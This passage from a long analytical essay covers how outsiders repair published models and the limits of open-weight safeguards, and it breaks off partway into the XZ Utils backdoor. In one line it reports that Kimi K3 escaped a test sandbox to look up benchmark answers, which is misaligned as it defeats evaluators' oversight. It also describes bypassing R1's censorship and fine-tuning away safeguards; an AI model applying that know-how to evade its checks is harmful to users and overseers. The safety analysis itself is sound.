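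In the plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another application. For example, a company whose pump used a trained model to predict glucose could retrain the model on data from more patients and release the new weights if they passed the tests in the plan.

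Such a plan would suit routine improvements better than the kind of change OpenAPS users asked for. The changes must be specific and keep the device within its intended use. A maker whose system was cleared for announced meals would probably need a new review before telling patients they could stop announcing them. OpenAPS could add that function as soon as someone had written it, years before CLOSE IT tested it in a randomised trial.

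Only the maker can use the plan, so a patient who finds and fixes a fault in a cleared device still has to persuade the maker to adopt the fix. The maker could then test the patient's code as it would its own, and if the change fell within the plan, every user could receive it without building anything.

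## gpt-oss, Gemma and DeepSeek R1: how outsiders repair a published model

A trained model can give a wrong answer because of a bug in the ordinary software that every model needs to prepare its input and read its output, just as a bug in OpenAPS can cause a wrong dose. If that software is correct, the defect is in the weights and can't be fixed by editing a line of code. Outsiders have repaired both kinds of defect in published language models. Makers have adopted some of the repairs to code, but a well-known repair to weights became a separate model.

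### Good weights, wrong settings

A tokenizer converts text into tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words that a language model can process. The chat template arranges the conversation in the format the model learned in training, using special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. When the model produces a stop token, the program ends the answer. One wrong setting in the tokenizer, template or stop tokens can make good weights give bad answers. A robot vacuum could have a similar fault if its software swapped red and blue in the camera picture before passing it to the model.

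Google's first Gemma models, from 2024, had several such faults. Daniel and Michael Han, brothers who develop a fine-tuning program called Unsloth, found eight in about a week and listed them in Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024). One was a rounding error. A model uses each token's position to represent word order, and one version of the Gemma code stored positions in bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. The brothers knew this was wrong because Google DeepMind's own code used whole numbers. Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models, soon added their correction for the same problem to its software library.

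The brothers had no revenue or funding at the time, so the Gemma case supports Raymond's claim that a fix will be obvious to someone. They also had something to compare the faulty code with, which matters in most of these repairs.

The same weights can work on one chip and fail on another. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, in bfloat16. Some older chips lack that format, and float16, a common substitute, cannot hold numbers as large as bfloat16 can. Unsloth's *gpt-oss* guide reports that calculations in float16 eventually overflowed to infinity, so Unsloth switched the affected steps to a larger format. A device maker could cause a similar fault by moving a model to a cheaper chip.

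Gemma 4, from 2026, includes models small enough to run on a phone. In *Gemma 4 Mobile Development*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes a model that repeats itself or loops endlessly on one word. The cause is a duplicate start token. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, often adds the token even though the template already contains it. Deleting one of the two tokens fixes the problem without retraining the model.

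### A repair to Phi-4, and the fault it caused

Microsoft published Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on Hugging Face in January 2025. Users soon reported strange or wrong answers. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recalls seeing an end-of-turn marker at the end of the model's replies.

In a Reddit post about Unsloth's work, Daniel Han explained how he found the cause. He ran the model and noticed that the template opened a new assistant turn even when he had switched that option off. He then read the settings and found that the end-of-text token was also used to mark the start of a text and as padding. Padding is filler that makes all the examples in a training batch the same length, and training software ignores it when calculating the model's errors. When the same token also marks the end of a text, the software ignores that marker too, so a fine-tuned model may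 never learn to stop.

Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) describes the changes, none of which required retraining. Unsloth made the end-of-turn marker the end token, assigned an unused token to padding, and changed the template to open an assistant turn only on request.

The evidence that the corrections improved the model is weaker than the evidence that it had errors. Unsloth reports that its corrected version scored as well as Microsoft's or better on a public leaderboard, and one user saw an improvement on a private multiple-choice test. But Unsloth had also rearranged the model into the format of Meta's Llama models, so the leaderboard scores don't isolate the effect of the corrections, even though Han checked that the rearranged weights were equivalent.

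In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, the Microsoft developer gugarosa proposed the changes for the official model and ran extra tests to make sure it lost no abilities. A commenter asked whether a different end token might make the model stop too early or become incoherent. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was testing for this, among other things, because the model had seen the end-of-text marker in early training and the end-of-turn marker only in fine-tuning. Microsoft then adopted the changes. One user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that this had taken almost a month, and that many people would probably never update the faulty copies they had already downloaded.

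The repair also introduced a new fault. Microsoft's *generation_config.json*, which lists the markers that make a program stop generating text, originally included both markers. After the repair it listed only the end-of-turn marker, but Phi-4 still ends many short answers with the end-of-text marker. In an example from a later proposal on Microsoft's model page, the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the end-of-text marker and 0.27 to the end-of-turn marker after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A program that always chooses the likeliest token picks the end-of-text marker, no longer treats it as a stop, and generates unrelated text until it reaches the length limit.

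gugarosa also opened this second proposal, about a year or more after the first. It restores both stop tokens in Microsoft's file and keeps Unsloth's other changes. Microsoft had tested for almost exactly this risk and still missed it, although the change was one number in a file that anyone could read. Because the file was readable, though, someone could eventually find the cause and reverse that one number.

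### What a wrong template can cost

OpenAI gave outsiders a good reference for gpt-oss by publishing a written specification and Harmony, a program that formats conversations correctly. Unsloth compared the chat template with Harmony's output and found extra blank lines, unwanted backslashes and reasoning that the template labelled as a final answer. *Errors in chat template compared to spec* describes faults with tool calls that another user found by reading the specification.

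A proposal on OpenAI's page for the smaller gpt-oss model measured the effect of one template fault. The model assigns each part of its output to a channel, such as "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for the answer and "commentary" for calls to outside tools. The template offered the commentary channel even when a request included no tools. Removing it in those cases changed the scores on a benchmark of function calling:

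| Test | Original template | Changed template |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests from real users | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| Simple Python functions | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Simple Java functions | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Recognising that no function fits | 99.9% | 93.8% |

These are the proposer's own figures. If they are right, anyone who tested gpt-oss this way with the original template would have seriously underestimated the weights. The one score that fell, from 99.9%, was probably inflated by the fault, because a model that returns nothing usable will almost always pass a test that rewards it for not calling a function.

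OpenAI has adopted outside corrections piecemeal. Unsloth says some of its fixes went into the official model, but the change it links to, OpenAI's *Update chat_template.jinja*, only moves a blank line and credits a different contributor, Quentin Gallouédec. OpenAI also added a missing stop token in a change co-written by a Hugging Face employee. Another volunteer publishes a *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which combines fixes from Unsloth and the ggml-org project with new ones that prevent crashes. Users have to choose among several templates and work out which faults each one still contains.

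### DeepSeek R1: a defect in the weights

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. R1 avoids questions about subjects such as Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. This is a defect for someone who wants an accurate answer, but not a malfunction from DeepSeek's point of view, since Chinese rules constrained how the company trained the model.

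When a chatbot on a company's website censors a subject, outsiders can't tell whether the model itself is responsible, because the service may also include hidden instructions and filters, as Michaelov and colleagues note. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1 censored the same subjects when people ran it on their own computers, so at least part of the cause had to be in the weights.

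They assembled about 10,030 English prompts that triggered the censorship. They took the topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and another language model. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on all of the prompts, giving a standard answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest.

Naseh and colleagues also removed every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe. In an older collection of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83%, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves. Someone who tried to repair R1 by training it to answer everything in that collection could have weakened its safeguards along with its censorship.

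The researchers found a prompting method that bypassed R1's censorship in about 98% of cases. The model apparently still contained much of the censored information, so a repair mainly had to change when R1 used that information, rather than teach it new facts.

### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of DeepSeek R1 called R1 1776 in 2025. Its experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity used these to build a classifier, a program that recognises questions on such subjects in several languages, and ran it on questions from its own users. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that Perplexity kept only questions users had given it permission to use. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that this produced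 40,000 prompts. Perplexity also collected factual answers and trained R1 further on the prompts and answers.

eWeek describes one result. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 had repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans and cyberattacks against American companies.

Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether it evaded the questions or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and its model card, *R1 1776*, reports scores "on par with the base R1 model".

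Perplexity was right to test for side effects as well as for the intended improvement, but it chose both the training subjects and the test. If its experts overlooked a subject, the model might still censor it and pass. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to look for such gaps. A program writes the beginning of the model's answer, for example a statement that the model remembers the full list of forbidden topics, followed by the number one, and the model continues the list. The program then checks which of those subjects the model refuses to discuss, and uses them to find more. A repairer could run this search before and after retraining and compare the lists.

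Perplexity wanted the model to be "fully 'uncensored'" on a broad range of sensitive subjects, but its correction did not fully achieve this. A later comparison of versions of DeepSeek's models, reproduced by radio.at, found that R1 1776 and a similar version from Microsoft were only slightly more permissive about US political speech. Microsoft's version had more outright refusals than any other DeepSeek V3-based model in the comparison. These findings are compatible with Perplexity's results on China, but they suggest that training on one group of subjects did little to make the models more permissive about another.

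Other people have removed R1's censorship by finding the weights most closely associated with it and deleting or editing them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that the modified versions largely kept their benchmark scores. It concludes that the censorship can be removed, but that removing it doesn't uncover a neutral model underneath.

Outsiders can test R1 1776 because Perplexity published the weights, but repeating or improving the repair is harder. Shortly after the release, Jefeng asked in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* for the prompts and answers, but Perplexity does not seem to have published them. Without them, nobody outside Perplexity can check whether the "factual" answers were also biased.

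### Four ways to change weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. The software compares the model's answers with the desired ones, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for many batches of examples. The result is a complete new set of weights, which for R1 1776 takes up about 1.3 terabytes (671 billion weights of two bytes each).

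A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, is much smaller. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the number of weights in W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W. It can't change them independently, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. A repair that needs a more complicated change to W needs a higher rank, which makes the file larger.

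Training an adapter also takes less memory. Unsloth says its software can fine-tune Phi-4 this way in under 15 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics chip that Google offers for free. A maker could send the adapter to a device as a small update. The device could then add the adapter's weights (BA) to the model's weights (W) once and run the model at its normal speed.

Direct editing tries to correct a single stored fact without a long training run. Say the model gives the wrong capital for a country. When it reads the country's name, one of its matrices W receives a list of numbers k and produces Wk, which leads to the wrong answer. If the repairer can work out an output v that would lead to the right answer, the simplest edit is:

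W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v. But the edit also affects other countries. If another country's name produces the list q, its output changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀq / kᵀk. A ratio of 0 leaves that output unchanged, while a ratio of 0.6 moves it 60% as much as the first country's, which may be enough to make a correct answer wrong. More careful editing methods try to limit this spillover. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) mentions learned editors, separate models that adjust a fine-tuning step so that it affects only the intended behaviour.

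Task vectors are a way of combining repairs that people have already made. If θ stands for all the weights of the original model and θᵢ for those of a fine-tuned copy, the task vector τᵢ is the difference between them, θᵢ − θ. Adding several to the original gives:

θ′ = θ + Σλᵢτᵢ

Each λᵢ sets how strongly to apply one repair. With two repairs and both values at one half, θ′ is the average of the two fine-tuned models. The copies must have the same structure and normally the same ancestor, because otherwise a weight in one has no counterpart in the other.

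### Developing a model like open-source software

These methods let many people improve one model in small steps. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 2023 that they should do so, much as programmers develop open-source software. Contributors would download the model, change it and send it back, and the project would test the change and merge it into the next version. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), a paper Raffel co-wrote, describes a tool for this purpose and criticizes the present practice, in which a central team usually trains a model and rarely updates it. The paper borrows Raymond's image of replacing a cathedral with a bazaar.

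Git-Theta extends Git, the program most developers use to record changes to source code, to handle models. Git's usual extension for large files treats a model's weights as one block, so changing a single number means storing the whole file again. Git-Theta divides the weights into groups, such as individual matrices, and stores only the groups that have changed, in the most compact form available. For an adapter, it stores the two thin matrices and reconstructs the full weights from the earlier version when needed.

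Kandpal and colleagues tried this on a language model with 3 billion weights. Storing the model after training an adapter took 0.27 gigabytes with Git-Theta and 11.4 gigabytes with the ordinary extension. Git-Theta saved little space after full fine-tuning, because almost every weight had changed. It was also slower, taking nearly 8 minutes to record the adapter, compared with a little over 2 minutes for the ordinary extension.

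If two contributors have changed the same group of weights, Git-Theta lets the user keep either version, go back to the original or average the two.

Hao and colleagues' tool, MGit, records how models descend from one another. Each model in its family tree can carry tests and the instructions that produced it from its parent. If someone repairs the parent, MGit can rerun those instructions to produce new versions of all the descendants. It keeps the old versions so that users can check the new ones before using them. MGit can also reconstruct a missing family tree by comparing weights, which would help someone find out which products had inherited a faulty model. It placed 22 of 23 models from Hugging Face correctly.

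If two people change the same layer of a network, MGit requires a human to resolve the conflict. If they change different layers and one layer's output reaches the other, or both layers' outputs reach the same later layer, the merge needs tests. Any other merge can go ahead automatically. In most networks each layer feeds the next, so almost no merge can go ahead automatically. Two adapters that each alter every layer will always conflict.

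### Why merging weights is harder than merging code

A reviewer could see that one stop token had disappeared from the Phi-4 file. Git-Theta can show that a matrix has changed, but not whether the change makes a vacuum better at detecting glass or worse at detecting stairs. A dishonest contributor could also exploit the reviewer's inability to tell what a change does.

Two repairs that work separately can also interfere with each other when combined. If a weight is 0.50 in the original model, one volunteer's repair for glass doors might raise it to 0.70, and another's repair for cables might lower it to 0.35. Adding both task vectors at full strength would give 0.55, and averaging the two models would give 0.525. Neither volunteer tested a repair with either of these values. Other weights may compensate, or both repairs may stop working.

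Some combinations do work. Kandpal and colleagues trained one copy of the model on a set of exercises called RTE and another on a set called ANLI. In both, the model must judge whether one statement follows from another. The average of the two copies did better on RTE than the copy trained on RTE alone. However, an earlier training step, on a third set of the same kind, had slightly lowered the RTE score. The tasks were also closely related, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that repairs for glass and cables would help each other.

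Hao and colleagues tested whether a repair to a parent model would carry over to its descendants. They trained a language model further on slightly altered text to help it handle such text, then used MGit to recreate its descendants for a range of tasks using their original training data. Performance improved on most combinations of task and alteration, but not all. Someone who checked only the average could have missed a new fault in one task and passed it on to users.

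Tests are therefore the only dependable way to find a regression, but no set of tests is complete. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that checking how a change affects a model's output could, in the worst case, require evaluating the model on every possible input. If a device runs compressed weights, a volunteer has to test those too, because compression changes the weights again.

Testing takes much more work when owners can combine repairs. Ten independent repairs allow 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. A project would probably have to publish a few tested combinations, as Linux distributions do, and leave users to test any others. It would also need to keep the training examples for each repair, so that a maintainer could retrain the model on all of them together when merging fails.

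### Joint repair or separate copies

Kandpal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people almost never build models collaboratively. They counted more than 10,000 variants of BERT, an older Google language model, on Hugging Face and asked what would happen if people could combine all that work.

More recent evidence is mixed. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 200,000 recorded changes to over 50,000 models on Hugging Face. It concludes that the pattern fits gradual refinement, and that projects with more intensive collaboration are better documented. But the models average only about four changes each, and some changes concern documentation or settings. The study also doesn't establish whether a repair to one model's weights ever reaches another.

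R1 1776 looks much more like a separate copy. Hugging Face listed it among 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, and R1 1776 itself had 11 fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones. Perplexity's page recorded about 57,000 downloads in a month, so people used the repair. DeepSeek would probably not have merged it because of the rules it works under. Even a willing maker would have had to test a change to hundreds of billions of weights without seeing the training data.

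Repairs to the surrounding code spread more easily. The day after Microsoft adopted Unsloth's Phi-4 changes, eleius asked in *Update* whether a compressed copy of the model needed them too. The copy's maintainer had already made most of them by hand. This is a kind of joint repair, but it depends on each maintainer hearing about the fix and each user downloading the model again.

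## Kimi K3.1 Pro: defects that cannot be recalled after release

People who had downloaded the faulty Phi-4 had a good reason to switch to Microsoft's corrected version, but someone who downloads a model because it is good at breaking into computers has no reason to accept a correction that makes it worse at this. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights.

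Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October and published the weights in November. Its Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights under the company's own licence.

### What the hacking test measures

K3.1 Pro became better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributes this to security material in the general training data and some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

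To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses real, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code an attacker chooses, with the software's usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

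| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the further training would have raised the score 57 points above K3's, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain. An attacker can also keep trying after the third attempt.

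K3.1 Pro's score of 81% comes from a test that provides a known flaw and a hint about it. A real attacker would first have to reach a machine that still has the flaw, so the score isn't the share of computers that K3.1 Pro could break into. On a laptop with current updates, a patch has usually fixed the flaw. The score is most worrying for devices past their end of support, such as an old robot vacuum or thermostat. These may run an old version of Linux for years, and anyone can read about the flaws that later versions corrected.

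NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the predecessor, K3, reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step count understates how far K3 was from finishing. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, American and British government agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. K3.1 Pro would probably get further, since it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 in Moonshot's test, though that test covered exploiting single programs, which is only part of such an attack.

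### Why the correction had to come first

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered only through its own service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

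Hugging Face and similar sites can take down a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers this a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy from somebody who saved one. The report also points out that companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the original developer can't make them adopt a correction.

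The developer may not even know who they are. Casper and colleagues estimate that using the weights to reconstruct the family tree of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Most methods for doing this also assume that each model has one parent, so they don't cover models made by merging several others.

K3.1 Pro's size makes the recall problem a little less serious. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 2.8 terabytes, far too much for a home computer, so many people will use it through hosting companies. If Moonshot published a corrected version, those companies could switch all their customers to it at once, but an attacker who can afford the hardware could keep the old version.

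The best time to find a defect is therefore while the developer still has the only copy. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release, or releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro on its own servers for up to 12 days before the weights were due, long enough to notice an obvious fault but probably not a rare one. Some faults emerge only when a model gets an unusual opportunity. K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train later models not to do this, but existing copies of K3 will keep the tendency unless their users retrain them.

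### How much retraining the safeguards withstand

A company that hosts a model can place filters around it to block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who downloads the model can switch those filters off. Safeguards in the weights last longer, but fine-tuning can remove them too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some of those people probably just wanted fewer needless refusals. But modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

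Researchers test a safeguard by retraining the model on harmful examples and counting the steps, or batches of examples, until the unwanted behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues summarise how long different safeguards last:

| Safeguard | Later training it withstood | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter outside the model | None needed to remove it | The user controls it |
| Ordinary safety training and "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget a subject | Often only dozens of steps | Mostly hides knowledge that is still there |
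| Training designed to resist tampering | At best several hundred steps in tests by other researchers | Stronger versions damage general knowledge and fluency |
| Removing a subject from the training data | Thousands of steps in some experiments on biology | The model can still use a document that supplies the information |

Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. This may conflict less than it seems to with the figure of several hundred steps, because 10,000 examples in batches of 32 amount to only about 313 steps.

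Filtering the training data works better because a model cannot recover something it never learned. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage over defences added after training at about ten times. In one of the biology experiments, filtering needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting model knew little about biological threats, but it could answer questions about them if given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker who can find the right paper can therefore get around much of the protection without retraining the model.

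Even thousands of steps may be a low barrier, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That price presumably applies to models much smaller than K3.1 Pro, which needs a lot of expensive hardware just to run. Finding suitable harmful examples may be harder than paying for the computation, but nobody seems to know how much harder.

Filtering also seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It has done less for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness, and one attempt on gpt-oss had no useful effect. Hacking is particularly difficult to remove because a programmer who understands how memory errors happen can either prevent or exploit them, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability.

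Moonshot's modest result fits this, but another possible reason is that K3.1 Pro began as a copy of K3, so removing material from the later training data left whatever K3 had already learned. Models acquire most of their knowledge early in training, and developers find it hard to remove later. A model trained on filtered data from the beginning might have scored well below 81%, but Moonshot would have had to train it from scratch.

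Maier's account of the comparison doesn't mention any test of how quickly an attacker could restore the missing 9.5 points. Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, and found that only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported the results of deliberately retraining the model for harm.

### Does the comparison with software hold?

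Software developers have long argued about whether to publish the vulnerabilities they find. Publication shows attackers where to look, but it also lets the maker write a patch and users install it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether the same reasoning applies to AI research. They argued that publication helps defenders most when a fix is easy to find and distribute. Misuse of AI often has no such fix. If a model writes convincing fraudulent letters, nobody can send a patch to the people who receive them.

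Hacking is partly an exception, because its targets are programs, which people can patch. Moonshot says open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A volunteer who maintains firmware for an abandoned router could use K3.1 Pro to look for flaws without paying for a closed model or sending the code to another company.

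But Shevlane and Dafoe's condition that a fix must spread matters as much as the one about cost. If K3.1 Pro helps somebody find a flaw in the Linux kernel, companies can patch their servers within days, but a television that runs only signed firmware will never get the patch if its maker has stopped issuing updates. Publishing the model would then help an attacker, while the owner could only disconnect the television. Open weights would be less dangerous for such devices if owners could install their own patches, which is an argument for unlocking the devices.

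The best-known reply to general warnings about open models is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They argued for assessing marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. A model that explains a known hacking method adds little if the explanation is easy to find online. They found that most research at the time had not measured marginal risk.

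OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into computer systems. It then compared the retrained model with other open and closed models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already rated below its threshold for high risk.

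Moonshot's justification also relies on such a comparison. The company says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's competing model to below it. By that measure, an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little from K3.1 Pro.

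The comparison with closed models is less convincing, because a score doesn't reflect who can use the model and how. The company behind a closed model can watch for attacks, close a customer's account or add a filter, but nobody can do this to a private copy of K3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, but still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The delay gives defenders time to prepare, which again helps only those who can install patches.

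Marginal risk is also a weaker test when many companies use it. DeepSeek's release makes Moonshot's look less significant, and Moonshot's will do the same for the next company's. Bengio and colleagues warn that each step can seem acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. A company can avoid this by comparing its model with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor. K3.1 Pro is a very large step from K3, which was released only months earlier.

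Open weights also have safety benefits. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. The research on its censorship depended on this access. Outsiders can now run their own hacking tests on K3.1 Pro and try retraining it. They can't repeat Moonshot's main comparison, because the company published only the filtered version. Publishing the dangerous, unfiltered version would defeat the purpose of filtering, but Moonshot could let a government institute test both.

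### When the owner wants the fix

The objection that released weights can't be recalled is strongest when a user prefers the defective model. The owner of a vacuum that runs into glass doors will want better weights if volunteers publish them, and an owner who misses the announcement mostly harms their own vacuum. Old copies are still a problem, but a notice in the app or an automatic update would reach most of them. The maker can send such an update even if the weights are public, since publishing them doesn't disconnect the device from its update server.

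A small model that outlines glass in a picture also has little potential for misuse, because no amount of fine-tuning can make it write a program that attacks a server. Rules written with K3.1 Pro in mind would be excessive for it.

Some devices fall between these cases. A driver who installs a version of openpilot with weaker safety checks may not want the stronger checks back, and other people on the road share the danger. Parents of children who use Moxie would want a filter that stops the robot from saying something harmful, but somebody could copy the general language model out of the robot and use it for many other things. For a maker deciding whether to publish, what the model can do outside the product and whether the people who run it would accept a correction matter more than whether the product contains AI.

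### Why firms publish weights or keep them

Publishing weights lets other companies build on a model and makes its developer better known, but it also lets competitors offer the same model. Moonshot can still earn money from K3.1 Pro because few customers could run it themselves. The company sells access to the model on its own servers, and to a version it says runs two to three times as fast.

Two other releases from late 2026 suggest that a model's position in the market also affects whether its developer releases the weights. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Alibaba had published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but when it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, it did not release them. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that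 Alibaba claims the model's performance rivals that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Amazon and Alibaba both rent out cloud computers that customers can use to run open models, so that business alone doesn't explain the difference. Amazon was competing with Chinese models that anyone could download, so it might have struggled to attract the same users with closed weights. Alibaba could hope to charge for a model that it considers equal to the best closed ones. K3.1 Pro doesn't quite fit this pattern, because Moonshot says it nearly matches Opus 5.5 on one coding test but still published the weights.

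Safety gives companies a weaker incentive. Casper and colleagues note that private developers currently have little to gain from research on durable safeguards, because users can eventually remove any of them. Law could change this. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered published weights, Moonshot might have to remove far more than it did or stop publishing its strongest models.

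A vacuum maker would have a different reason for withholding its weights. Its model poses little risk of misuse, but is small enough for a competitor to copy straight into another robot. The maker could publish the weights under a licence that forbids this, though it might struggle to prove a violation. Owners need the weights more once the maker has stopped selling and supporting the vacuum, and by then they are worth much less to a competitor.

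## XZ Utils: when a trusted volunteer is the attacker

Anyone who publishes software and invites repairs has to decide whose changes to accept. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the software. Jia Tan, who may have been one person or several, had spent more than two years earning the other maintainer's trust with useful work.

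### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and still maintained the software in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021, which was harmless, and the patches that followed apparently were too.

In April 2022 somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin took too long to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. A second person, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related project still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and said XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar then accused him of choking the project, and Ens suggested that he hand it over. Many of the email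 addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. They published their first release in March 2023. They also arranged for Google's automated testing service to send them its bug reports.

Collin had little reason to find the complaints unusual. Andres Freund, the engineer who later found the backdoor, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that maintainers constantly receive emails meant to make them feel guilty. More recently, AI-written bug reports have added to their workload. Freund advises maintainers to treat pressure to give up control as a serious warning sign.

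### The public code and the released package

A project's repository contains its source code and a record of every change. For each release, a maintainer packs the source into an archive, and Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora often compile their versions from it. The archive normally includes a few files that are not in the repository, so an extra file doesn't look suspicious.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of the hidden code to the repository, disguised as test files that nobody could read as text. The next day they released version 5.6.0. Only the release package contained the part that activated the backdoor, so anyone who compiled XZ straight from the repository got a harmless program.

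The target was SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't need XZ, but several distributions had modified it so that it indirectly loaded XZ's compression library. On those systems, Jia Tan could have run commands without logging in.

### How Freund found it

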